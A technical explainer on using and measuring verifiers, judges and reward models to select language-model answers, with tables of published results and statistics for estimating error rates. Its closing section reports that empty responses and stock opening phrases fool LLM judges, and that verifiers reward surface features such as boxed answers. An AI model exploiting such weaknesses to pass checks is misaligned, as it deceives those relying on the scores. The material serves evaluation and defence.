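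Another option is to average the scores within each group, since candidates with the same answer are all right or all wrong. In the example, this gives 3/8 with both verifiers. But averaging ignores the number of votes, so a single wrong candidate with a score of 0.90 would beat ten right ones with 0.85.

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared plain and weighted voting on five tasks. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model generated the candidate answers. A 7-billion-parameter verifier scored each step of the reasoning, and each candidate's weight was the product of its step scores. The table shows accuracy in percent and estimated computation per question in trillions of operations.

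| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench | ScienceQA | CommonsenseQA | Knights & Knaves | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote, N = 5 | 75.2 | 35.4 | 59.0 | 40.9 | 54.6 | 9.1 |
| Weighted vote, N = 5 | 78.0 | 38.6 | 61.5 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 52.0 |
| Plain vote, N = 25 | 76.5 | 38.7 | 63.4 | 46.6 | 56.0 | 44.6 |
| Weighted vote, N = 25 | 80.5 | 43.6 | 67.0 | 49.8 | 56.2 | 253.1 |

For the same number of candidates, weighting helped in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was the comparison with five candidates on Knights & Knaves, a set of 100 logic puzzles.

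The comparison changes when the methods use similar amounts of computation. A plain vote among 25 candidates needs slightly less computation than a weighted vote among five, because the verifier is much larger than the generator. The plain vote was clearly better on three tasks and level on OlympiadBench. The weighted vote won only on MATH, whose training problems supplied the verifier's training data. A developer with a small generator and a large verifier from another domain may do better to use the computation for more candidates. This might change with more computation, since majority voting tends to level off, but Fadeeva and colleagues didn't run a plain vote with the 140 or so candidates needed to match the computation in the last row.

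Neither a plain vote nor a weighted one can return an answer that no candidate contains. Fadeeva and colleagues' own method uses the verifier earlier, to accept or reject each reasoning step as the generator proposes it, and then takes a plain vote. Its best setting averaged 63.1% over the five tasks, against 59.4% for the weighted vote with 25 candidates, but used somewhat more compute.

Weighted voting can also do worse than choosing the answer with the top score. Kim, Jang and colleagues tested both methods on five sets of competition mathematics problems in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026). Weighted voting was less accurate than taking the top score on all five sets with a 7-billion-parameter step verifier, and on the two hardest sets with a small classifier. In one case, the classifier gave its highest score to the only correct candidate among 16, but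 the weighted vote selected a wrong answer.

### Scoring the reasoning in reverse

A verifier is most valuable when the right answer is in the minority, because that is where voting fails. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained an unusual verifier that does well in some of these cases. An ordinary classifier reads the question and the solution and predicts whether the answer is right. Korman's model reads the question and the proposed answer, and computes how likely the candidate's reasoning is, given both. The score is the average log-probability per token of the reasoning:

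$$s = \frac{1}{|C|+1}\,\log q(C, \text{end} \mid P, A)$$

$P$ is the question, $A$ is the candidate's answer, $C$ is the candidate's reasoning, $|C|$ is the number of tokens in that reasoning, and "end" is the token that closes it. The model runs one forward pass per candidate and generates no text.

Korman first trained the model only to reproduce reasoning that had led to right answers. The model largely ignored the answer, probably because it is much shorter than the reasoning. Korman therefore added a second training term that, for each question with both right and wrong samples, penalised the model unless the right samples scored higher on average by a set margin.

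Both the generator and the verifier came from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model. Korman tested them on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. The table gives the percentage of selected answers that were correct, with 32 candidates per question. It leaves out questions on which all candidates were right or all were wrong, since the selection method could not affect the result.

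| Questions | Number | Inverse verifier | Majority vote | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, all | 3,483 | 96.9 | 75.3 | 56.1 |
| Right candidates in the minority | 1,387 | 92.9 | 38.8 | 19.6 |
| Right candidates in the majority | 2,096 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 81.6 |
| GSM8K, all | 472 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 63.8 |
| Right candidates in the minority | 141 | 38.3 | 19.3 | 21.7 |
| Right candidates in the majority | 331 | 92.7 | 99.7 | 84.8 |

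On Countdown, the verifier found the right answer in 93% of the minority cases. When Korman let it stop at the first candidate that scored above a threshold, it reached 96.2% with about four candidates per question.

Countdown doesn't need a learned verifier. Without a reference solution, a short program can evaluate the proposed expression and check that it uses the given numbers. Countdown answers are also unusually informative because the expression shows how the solver reached the target.

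The verifier had much less success on GSM8K, where each answer is a single number. It got about 27 more questions right than majority vote when the right candidates were in the minority, and about 23 fewer when they were in the majority. The net gain is within the noise. The verifier would be more useful if the system could detect which case applied, but it can't without labels, and Bahuguna's results suggest that agreement among candidates is an unreliable guide on hard questions.

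Korman also tried two selection methods that need no verifier. Choosing the candidate with the shortest reasoning reached 86.9% on Countdown, well above majority vote, but only 69.9% on GSM8K, well below it. Choosing the response with the highest probability under the generator did no better than a random pick on GSM8K.

### A model that reasons before its verdict

A language model can also check a solution in writing before rating it. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 8 billion parameters to do this for two solutions at a time. The model receives the question and both solutions (without the generator's private reasoning), writes its analysis, and rates each solution from 0 to 10.

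Garg and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward that favours honest ratings. They convert a rating $v$ into a probability $\hat{p} = 0.1 + 0.08v$. The reward is $\log \hat{p}$ if the solution is right and $\log(1 - \hat{p})$ if it is wrong. A rating of 10 therefore gives a reward of −0.11 for a right solution and −2.30 for a wrong one, and a rating of 5 gives −0.69 either way. If a solution has a 70% chance of being right, the rating with the highest expected reward is 7.5, where $\hat{p}$ equals 0.7.

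On this scale, any chance of 90% or more gets the same best rating, 10, so the verifier has no incentive to separate two candidates that both look very good. Anyone using the ratings in a weighted vote should first convert them back to probabilities.

Because each solution gets its own rating, the verifier can reject both. Neither majority vote nor a judge that only picks the better of two solutions can do that. Garg and colleagues used this to decide when to stop generating candidates. Their system rates two candidates and generates more only if the verifier rates both as wrong. It was more accurate than majority vote when the limit on candidates was low, and about as accurate with fewer tokens when the limit was high. With a 32-billion-parameter generator, it scored 77% on the AIME 2025 competition, using three quarters of the tokens that majority vote needed. AIME has only 30 questions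 a year, so one question changes the score by more than three percentage points.

The written check is slow and takes a lot of compute. Kim and colleagues found that GenSelect, which prompts a language model to choose the best solution from a group, took about 130 seconds to choose from 16 candidates. That delay may be acceptable for a research problem, but not for a chatbot.

### Comparing candidates with one another

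Judges that score solutions one by one often give several of them the same score. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a judge limited to whole-number scores gave both solutions the same score in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They instead compute an expected score from the probabilities the judge assigns to all possible scores. If the judge assigns a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, the expected score is 4.4, so the solution ranks above one with 4.3 instead of tying with it.

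In one example, an ordinary judge using a five-point scale compared a right and a wrong solution 100 times. It scored the right one higher 12 times and tied the other 88. Breaking the ties with coin flips would have made it right about 56 times. Comparing expected scores instead picked the right solution 69 times on the same scale and 77 times on a 20-point scale. In the other 23 comparisons on the 20-point scale, the wrong solution scored higher, so some of the ties had masked the judge's weakness at telling the two solutions apart.

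To choose among many candidates, Kwok and colleagues run a tournament in which the judge compares two at a time. Comparing every pair of 20 candidates would take 190 comparisons. A shorter version arranges the candidates in a random ring and compares neighbours, so each candidate appears once in first position and once in second, which cancels any preference for one position. It then compares the $k$ best candidates with each other and with all the rest. The whole procedure takes $N + k(N-k) + k(k-1)/2$ comparisons, or 74 for $N = 20$ and $k = 3$. With five candidates and $k = 2$ the formula gives 12, more than the 10 possible pairs, so the shorter version reduces the number of comparisons only for larger groups. Each comparison also takes a lot of compute, because the main experiments used three criteria and eight repetitions for each.

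The method raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.1% to 86.5% by choosing among five GPT-5.5 runs per task. A perfect choice would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, the method chose among one attempt from each of three models and reached 78.2%. The best of those models scored 76.8% alone, so the method solved about seven more issues.

These tasks are long agent runs, so the results may not carry over to discrete answers. The tournament could be much shorter for discrete answers, because a system would only need to compare one representative of each answer. The five marble candidates would need one comparison instead of ten, although a correct answer might lose if its representative is poorly written.

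A joint verifier evaluates all the candidates at once. Kim and colleagues built one, the Multi-Sequence Verifier, from a single transformer layer that takes as input the generator's internal representation of each final answer. Part of the layer compares all candidates, part processes each one separately, and part connects only those with equivalent answers. The layer also receives the share of candidates that agree with each answer, so it can learn how much weight to give agreement. The verifier takes 0.006 seconds for 16 candidates.

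With 64 candidates from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the joint verifier scored 58.7% on AMC12, a school mathematics competition. The best verifier that scored candidates separately, a 7-billion-parameter model, reached 55.2%. Majority vote was the worst method on all five datasets. A version of the joint verifier trained to see one candidate at a time did no better than a simple classifier, so the improvement seems to come from seeing the other candidates.

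The joint verifier was also less sensitive to faulty grouping. Kim and colleagues replaced the equivalence test with a coin flip and retrained the verifier. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, its accuracy dropped from 34.8% to 33.6%, while a classifier with weighted voting dropped from 32.1% to 24.6%. But the method requires access to the generator's internals, which rules out most commercial models. All the tests were in mathematics, and the method's advantage was consistent only with about 16 or more candidates.

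### Combining weak verifiers

Developers can choose among dozens of open reward models (models trained to score responses) and judges, none of them reliable. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) combined 33 of them in a system called Weaver. Averaging their scores gives good and bad verifiers equal weight. Weights learned from plenty of labelled data did up to 11 points better than averaging, but such data is usually unavailable, so Weaver estimates the weights mostly from how often the verifiers agree.

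It first turns every score into an accept or reject vote and drops the least useful verifiers. Let $p$ be the share of candidates that are right, which Weaver estimates from a handful of labelled questions, and let $t_i$ and $f_i$ be the true-accept and false-accept rates of verifier $i$. If two verifiers make their mistakes independently, then

$$\Pr(i \text{ and } j \text{ both accept}) = p\,t_i t_j + (1-p)\,f_i f_j.$$

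Counting the left side requires no labels. With many verifiers there are many such equations, and Weaver searches for the error rates that fit them best.

Bayes' rule combines the verifiers' votes into a probability that a candidate answer is correct. Suppose 40% of candidates are correct, so the starting odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. The first verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. It accepts this candidate, which multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The second accepts 70% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, so its acceptance multiplies the odds by only 1.4. The third accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, but it rejects this candidate, which multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.7. The final odds are 1.2, a probability of 55%.

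The weak point is the assumption that verifiers make mistakes independently. If many verifiers score long answers higher, they will agree with one another for a reason unrelated to correctness, and the equations will count that agreement as accuracy. Real judges share mistakes, and Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

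Weaver still did very well. The table shows results, in percent, when Llama 3.3 70B generated 100 candidate answers per question. The two MMLU sets contain multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 |
| Top-ranked single reward model | 78.2 | 49.7 | 86.0 | 77.0 |
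| Average of ten reward models | 75.4 | 41.3 | 88.1 | 71.4 |
| Self-verification | 78.1 | 43.1 | 82.0 | 69.5 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 |
| Coverage | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tried separate weights for easy and hard questions, sorted by the observed share of correct candidate answers. A deployed system wouldn't know that share, so any gain from the sorting would overstate what the system could achieve. Weaver also needs a batch of questions from the same task before it can estimate its weights.

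Weaver requires a lot of computation because up to 33 verifiers must score each of the 100 candidates. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a model with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score, and it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. They report that the full system uses 35.35 exaFLOPs per question and the small model uses 1.01, a reduction of 97%, but they also report a reduction of 99.97%. Both figures can be right if the exaFLOP totals include generating the candidates, which takes the same computation in both cases, and the 99.97% covers only scoring them.

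### The best method depends on the task

If Weaver is excluded, no method in the table above is best on all four benchmarks. Majority vote leads on MATH-500, the single reward model on GPQA and MMLU Pro, and the average of ten reward models on MMLU College. That average does worse than taking the first candidate on MATH-500 and GPQA, so a developer who chose it after testing only on MMLU College would have chosen badly for those two. Self-verification, in which a model with no special training checks the candidates, made almost no difference on any of the four.

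Despite its lead, Weaver isn't necessarily the best choice for every budget, and its accuracy depends on the task and the models. With an 8-billion-parameter generator and verifiers no larger, it reached 80.0% on MATH-500 but 47.1% on GPQA. Majority vote with the same generator reached 69.0% and 30.5%, respectively.

Iyengar tested fixed rules for dividing a budget among generators, samples and verification on seven benchmarks. Each rule scored at least 2.5 points below the best choice in at least one setting. Using a small labelled sample of the task to choose the configuration came within 0.8 points of the best choice every time. A few hundred labelled candidates from the task are therefore likely to be a better guide than a ranking of verifiers on another benchmark.

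## Measuring a verifier's errors before relying on it

Before relying on a verifier's verdicts, a developer can measure its error rates on a modest set of labelled candidates from the task. Statisticians would call this set a pilot.

### Drawing the pilot

The test questions should be a random sample of those the system will face, and the candidate answers should come from the generator the system will use, with the same prompt and temperature. People mark each candidate right or wrong, or compare it with an answer key and check the doubtful cases by hand. The verifier then judges the same candidates without the key, using only the information it will have in deployment.

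The people who mark the answers shouldn't see the verifier's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, using a labelling form that displayed the judge's verdict. The paper acknowledges that this pulls the labels towards the judge's verdicts.

A pilot should use the generator's own mistakes, because wrong answers made by altering right ones are often too easy to catch. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight commercial models on false scientific claims. Some claims had one prominent detail changed, such as a number. In others, the evidence supported the prominent details, and the error lay in a less obvious part, such as a relationship between several facts. All eight models rejected these subtler claims less often on all three datasets, by 2 to 27 percentage points. If the verifier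 is an answer checker, it is useful to also include rewrites with a guaranteed meaning, like those in Xin's audit.

An evaluation of a verifier should report the true-accept rate, the false-accept rate and the verdict rate, each with an interval. A single overall figure can hide errors that cancel out. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* wrongly accepted 8 items and wrongly rejected 16, but its overall acceptance rate was off by only 4 points.

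Developers need an explicit rule for counting missing verdicts. Suppose a verifier sees 600 wrong answers, accepts 90, rejects 450 and crashes on 60. Its false-accept rate is 15% if crashes count as rejections, 16.7% if they are left out, and 20% if each counts as half an acceptance, as though the verdict were a coin flip. Zhou, Xu and colleagues used the last rule in *Variation in Verification* (2025). The best rule is to count a missing verdict the way the deployed system will treat it. The share of answers that received a verdict should be reported next to the false-accept rate.

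### How many wrong answers are enough?

A verifier with a false-accept rate of 1% would reject all of $n$ wrong answers with probability $0.99^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n = 299$. So a verifier must reject about 300 wrong answers, accepting none, before we can say with 95% confidence that its false-accept rate is below 1%. More generally, if a verifier accepts none of $n$ wrong answers, the 95% upper bound on its false-accept rate is roughly $3/n$.

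| Wrong answers tested, none accepted | Upper bound on the false-accept rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the verifier accepts even one, the developer needs 473 wrong answers to support the same 1% claim.

A generator that is right 90% of the time has to produce about 3,000 candidates to yield 300 wrong ones. If an answer key makes the wrong ones easy to find, the developer can keep all of them and only a random sample of the right ones. The true-accept and false-accept rates stay unbiased because the first is measured only on right answers and the second only on wrong ones. The precision changes, however, so the developer has to recompute it for the real mix of right and wrong answers.

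A less strict claim can be supported with fewer labels. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, the verifier accepted 360 of 400 right answers and 120 of 600 wrong ones. The 95% intervals are about 87% to 93% for the true-accept rate and 17% to 23% for the false-accept rate. With 100 answers and the same percentages, the intervals widen to about 77% to 96% and 12% to 32%.

These figures all assume independent answers, but answers to the same question are not independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of rule-based checkers in which failures had a correlation of 0.53 across eight responses to the same question. By the standard formula for clustered samples, eight such responses provide as much information as $8/(1 + 7 \times 0.53)$, or about 1.7, independent ones. Three hundred wrong answers from 38 questions would then provide about as much information as 64 independent ones. Differences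 in question difficulty may explain part of the correlation, but the pilot loses information either way.

For the 1% claim, the safest sample is one wrong answer from each of 300 questions. For other rates, the developer can compute an interval by repeatedly resampling whole questions, with all their candidates, and measuring how much the rate varies. This method fails when the verifier has accepted no wrong answers, because every resample then gives a rate of zero.

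### Ranking candidates for the same question

If the verifier gives scores, the usual summary is the AUC, the probability that a random correct candidate scores higher than a random wrong one, with a tie counting as half. (The name stands for the area under the curve that plots the true-accept rate against the false-accept rate at every threshold.) Guessing gives 50%. The software-repair verifier mentioned earlier had an AUC of 79% with all tasks pooled and 75% within a task. Iyengar reports that the verifier's average score for a task correlated at 0.59 with how often the generator solved it, so some of the pooled figure came from recognising easy tasks.

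The gap can be much larger. Take two questions with ten candidates each, and a verifier that recognises only whether a question is easy.

| Question | Right candidates | Wrong candidates | Score of every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |

Pooling the two questions gives 10 right and 10 wrong candidates, or 100 pairs. The right candidate scores higher in 81 pairs, because it belongs to the easy question and the wrong one belongs to the hard question. Another 18 pairs are ties, each of which counts as half, and the wrong candidate scores higher in the last pair. The pooled figure is therefore (81 + 9) / 100, or 90%. With a threshold of 0.5, the verifier also has a true-accept rate of 90% and a false-accept rate of 10%.

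Within each question, however, every comparison is a tie, so the figure is 50%. Best-of-10 so picks at random, and is right 90% of the time on the easy question and 10% on the hard one. This averages 50%, the same as the generator's accuracy without a verifier. In practice the ties would look suspicious, but adding a little random noise to the scores would remove them without changing the expected results.

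To measure how well a verifier ranks candidates, the developer takes each question that has both right and wrong candidates, computes the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right one scores higher, and averages these shares over the questions. This excludes questions whose candidates are all right or all wrong, which may be most of the pilot if the generator is strong, so the pilot may need more candidates per question.

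Even the within-question figure describes typical pairs, while best-of-N depends on the few highest scores, so the pilot should also test the full selection with the planned N. Pooled figures remain useful for a system that decides which questions to send to a human, because it must compare scores across questions.

### A stronger generator can make the verifier worse

Zhou and colleagues had 15 language models, 14 of them open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, judge one another's answers without a reference answer. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and many were multiple-choice. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. In all three subject areas, nearly every verifier accepted a larger share of wrong answers when they came from stronger models.

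Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kind of mistake each model makes. Weaker models contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while a stronger model may miss a case early and then reason consistently to a wrong answer. A separate model that searched the solutions for obvious errors found fewer as the generators improved. These generators are well behind current ones, so the exact rates are out of date, but the trend is a good reason not to reuse the rates.

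Fixed tests show the same effect. Iyengar looked at programs from 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks. The original tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set determined which programs were actually correct. The false-accept rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and the models ranked in almost the same order by false-accept rate as by accuracy.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) seems to report the opposite, that weaker models produce "false positives" more often, even though Iyengar's HumanEval data came from that paper's own release. But the paper measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while the false-accept rate is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. An invented example with 1,000 answers per generator shows how both results can hold.

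| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all accepted | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 900 | 100 |
| False-accept rate | 2% | 30% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 18 | 30 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 15% | 3% |

The stronger generator's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes so few that an accepted answer is still more likely to be correct. A developer who upgrades the generator may therefore see better results overall even as the verifier contributes less.

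If a verifier gives scores, setting a separate threshold for each generator may keep it from passing more of a stronger model's wrong answers. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score MATH-500 answers from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, which is about what chance would give. Apparently the larger model's right and wrong answers both got higher scores. A test suite has no threshold to adjust, and neither does a language model that writes only "correct" or "incorrect", unless the developer can read the probability of each word.

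### Hard questions

Difficulty mainly affects how often a verifier accepts right answers. Zhou and colleagues sorted problems by how often the 15 models solved them. The true-accept rate rose steadily as problems became easier, while the rejection of wrong answers showed no consistent trend. Gupta and Joshi, summarizing these results, report that verifiers rejected 49.0% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

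This is probably because a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares answers. On hard problems its own solution is more often wrong, so it more often rejects a correct answer that differs from its own. Zhou and colleagues found that the verifier had made a mistake in solving the problem in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. A larger verifier helped little there. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the true-accept rate and the rejection rate for wrong answers levelled off at about 65%, where guessing gives 50%.

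The overall true-accept rate therefore depends on the mix of questions. With the two rejection rates above, the rate would be 90% in a pilot where 80% of the right answers come from the easiest problems and 20% from the hardest. If those proportions were reversed in use, the same verifier would have a rate of 61%. The developer should report the pilot's results separately for easy and hard questions, and can sort the questions by the share of candidates that are right.

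Averaging error rates across questions can also make forecasts inaccurate. Iyengar tried to predict how much a majority vote of nine judge calls would improve on a single call for GPQA questions with 64 candidates each. The forecast based on error rates averaged over all questions was a gain of 10.0 points, but the actual gain was 4.8. The forecast based on each pilot question's own error rates was 4.6.

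### Correcting an observed acceptance rate

Once a developer knows a verifier's error rates, they can estimate how many answers in a large unlabelled set are right. Let $t$ be the true-accept rate, $f$ the false-accept rate, $A$ the share of answers the verifier accepts, and $\theta$ the share that are right. The accepted answers consist of right ones and wrong ones, so

$$A = t\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \theta = \frac{A - f}{t - f}.$$

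The Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978, estimates how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. Here, it estimates the share of answers that are correct. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers, 20% of incorrect answers, and 50% of all answers, the estimate is $(0.5 - 0.2)/(0.9 - 0.2)$, or 43%.

The raw acceptance rate isn't always too high. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel when two thirds of the answers are right. Above that point the raw rate is too low, so a generator that is right 95% of the time would appear to be right 86.5% of the time. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the correction for language-model judges and give an interval that accounts for uncertainty in all three measured rates:

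$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{(t-f)^2}\left[\frac{A(1-A)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{t(1-t)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of unlabelled answers, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the pilot. With 10,000 unlabelled answers and a pilot of 600 wrong and 400 right ones, the 95% interval around 43% runs from about 39% to 46%. A pilot a tenth as large gives 33% to 53%, however many unlabelled answers there are. When most answers are wrong, the false-accept term has the most weight in the formula, so adding wrong answers to the pilot usually narrows the interval most.

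The Rogan–Gladen correction isn't always more precise than the pilot alone. If the 1,000 pilot answers are a random sample from the full set, counting the right ones gives a margin of error of about 3 points, slightly better than the correction's 3.5. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a method that takes the share of right answers in the pilot and adjusts it by part of the difference between the verifier's acceptance rates on the full set and on the pilot. The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when the pilot has a different share of right answers from the full set, for example because the developer added extra wrong ones, but it requires the verifier's error rates to be the same in both.

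The main weakness of correcting for a verifier's errors is that the measured error rates must hold for the generator being evaluated. Suppose an old and a new generator are both right half the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers from each. The new generator's mistakes are more convincing, so the verifier accepts 40% of them, compared with 20% of the old one's. It then accepts 55% of all the old generator's answers and 65% of the new one's, a 10-point difference even though the two are equally accurate. Correcting the new figure with the old error rates gives 64%, which is barely closer to the true 50%.

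The estimate also becomes unstable when $t$ and $f$ are close. With rates of 0.6 and 0.5, a one-point error in the acceptance rate becomes a ten-point error in the result. Small pilots can produce impossible values. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one false-accept rate was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected figures were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the formula to estimate how often reviewers make similar comments, sets negative results to zero. This avoids impossible values, but a result of zero may then mean only that the error rates were wrong.

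No correction can recover information the verifier never provided. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that looked for defects in transaction agents' conversations. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, so the correction formula could only return zero or less, even though human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

The study also warns against measuring error rates on one kind of unit and applying them to another. This mistake is easy to make with best-of-N, where error rates measured on ordinary candidates don't apply to answers that the same verifier has already selected. If the system returns only accepted answers, the acceptance rate among them is 100%, and the formula gives $0.8/0.7$, or 114%.

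### Calibration

A verifier that outputs probabilities can rank candidates well and still be badly calibrated. To check calibration, the developer groups pilot candidates by score and compares each group's average score with the fraction of its candidates that are correct. If 200 candidates have scores near 0.8, about 160 should be correct. If only 120 are, the scores in that range are too high. A plot of these comparisons is called a reliability diagram.

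The Brier score summarises the errors in one number, the average of $(s - y)^2$, where $s$ is the stated probability that an answer is right and $y$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A stated probability of 0.8 gives a squared error of 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a verifier useful. If 40% of all candidates are right, a verifier that gives every one a score of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated but can't choose between any two. Its Brier score of 0.24 is a sensible baseline for comparing other verifiers. A verifier that ranks candidates well but gives inaccurate probabilities is easier to fix, because the developer can use labelled data to map each score to a better probability without changing the order.

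A verifier's scores can be perfectly calibrated across all candidates but badly calibrated on the ones selected. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, with ten candidates each. On easy questions, every candidate scores 0.9 and 99% of them are right. On hard questions, all ten candidates are wrong, but one scores 0.9 and the rest score zero. For every easy question and hard question together, 11 candidates score 0.9 and 9.9 of them are right on average, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. But best-of-10 returns a candidate with a score of 0.9 for every question, and only about half of these are right.

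A developer who wants to show users a probability, or abstain below some threshold, should check the verifier's calibration on the answers it selects. Kim and colleagues did this for answers selected from 64 candidates. Their joint verifier, which takes all the candidates as input at once, was better calibrated on the answers it chose than verifiers that scored each candidate separately. On individual AIME answers, its Brier score was about half that of a simple classifier. One would expect these results if the other candidates provide evidence of how hard the question is. However, all the generators were small open models.

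### Rejections made for the wrong reason

The false-accept rate counts every rejection of a wrong answer as a success, even if the verifier objected to a correct step and missed the real mistake. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, check its own answers to AIME and GPQA Diamond problems. A stronger model then judged whether each rejection was valid, meaning that the answer was wrong and the explanation identified the actual error. Only 25% of the rejections on GPQA and 26% on AIME were valid. Instructions to accept an answer only if every part of it had support raised these shares to 27% and 29%.

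If the system uses only the verdict, a bad explanation does no immediate harm. But the measured rejection rate may then reflect a general tendency to reject answers, including right ones. Comparing the verifier's verdicts on right and wrong candidates for the same question can reveal this. Explanations matter more if the generator uses them to revise its answer, since a false objection could lead it to change a correct step. In either case, reading a few dozen rejections from the pilot and recording how many identify the real error is useful.

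Stricter instructions don't reliably fix the problem. Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 3.0 Flash on scientific claims with five prompts ranging from lenient to strict. The stricter prompts made it reject more false claims but also more true ones, trading one kind of error for the other along a single curve. A developer who compares two prompts by false-accept rate alone would therefore always prefer the stricter one.

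## Verifiers that reward surface features, and how to test for them

A verifier can have good error rates in a pilot without checking any answers if some surface feature correlates with correctness. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 candidates, half of them correct. Of the 500 correct candidates, 400 put the final answer in a box. Only 100 of the 500 incorrect ones do, because many of the others rambled or broke off. A classifier that detects only the box accepts 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the incorrect ones. Training can produce such a classifier because it favours any feature that predicts the labels, and a box is far easier to detect than an algebra error.

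If the developer then fine-tunes the generator to box every answer, the same classifier accepts them all. A pilot sample from the old generator would not have revealed this problem.

Length and tone can work the same way. Long solutions may be wrong more often because hard questions need longer ones, and a generator may often be wrong when it hedges. These cues have some value, and a human marker would also distrust a solution that stops halfway. They fail when candidates differ in the feature for reasons unrelated to correctness, or when every candidate has it.

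### Why selection magnifies a small preference

A feature that is rare among wrong answers can decide most selections, because best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest score. Suppose 70% of candidates are wrong, and 5% of the wrong ones have a feature the verifier rewards, such as a confident closing line. Each candidate then has a 3.5% chance of being wrong and having the feature. The chance that at least one of 16 independent candidates meets both conditions is $1 - 0.965^{16}$, or 43%. With 64 candidates it is 90%.

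To see how this affects accuracy, suppose the feature occurs in 10% of right answers and is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose also that the verifier is perfect except that it ranks every candidate with the feature above every candidate without it.

| Candidates | Chance of a wrong candidate with the feature | Selected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 30% |
| 4 | 13% | 68% |
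| 8 | 25% | 74% |
| 16 | 43% | 64% |
| 64 | 90% | 47% |

Accuracy rises at first because a larger group is more likely to contain a right answer. It then falls because a large group nearly always contains a candidate with the feature, and only 46% of those candidates are right. A perfect verifier would reach 94% with 8 candidates and almost 100% with 64.

A developer who tested this verifier with four candidates and deployed it with 64 would see 68% in the test and 47% in use. Real preferences for surface features are weaker than this one, so the decline should be slower and start later. Performance with the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained also rose and then fell, peaking at about 400 candidates.

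### Answers with nothing in them

The simplest way to test a verifier is to give it a response that contains no answer, since accepting one is always an error. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave language models a question, the reference answer and one of ten such responses, and asked whether the response matched the reference. Some of the ten were blank or only punctuation, and the others were stock phrases that open a solution. The questions came from five sets, three in mathematics and two covering many subjects.

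The table shows these false-accept rates alongside the same judges' accuracy on Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench, which uses ordinary responses. All figures are percentages, and the worst case is the highest false-accept rate for any one response on any one question set.

| Judge | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case | Accuracy on ordinary responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | 92.5 |
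| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | 94.3 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 94.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | 89.1 |
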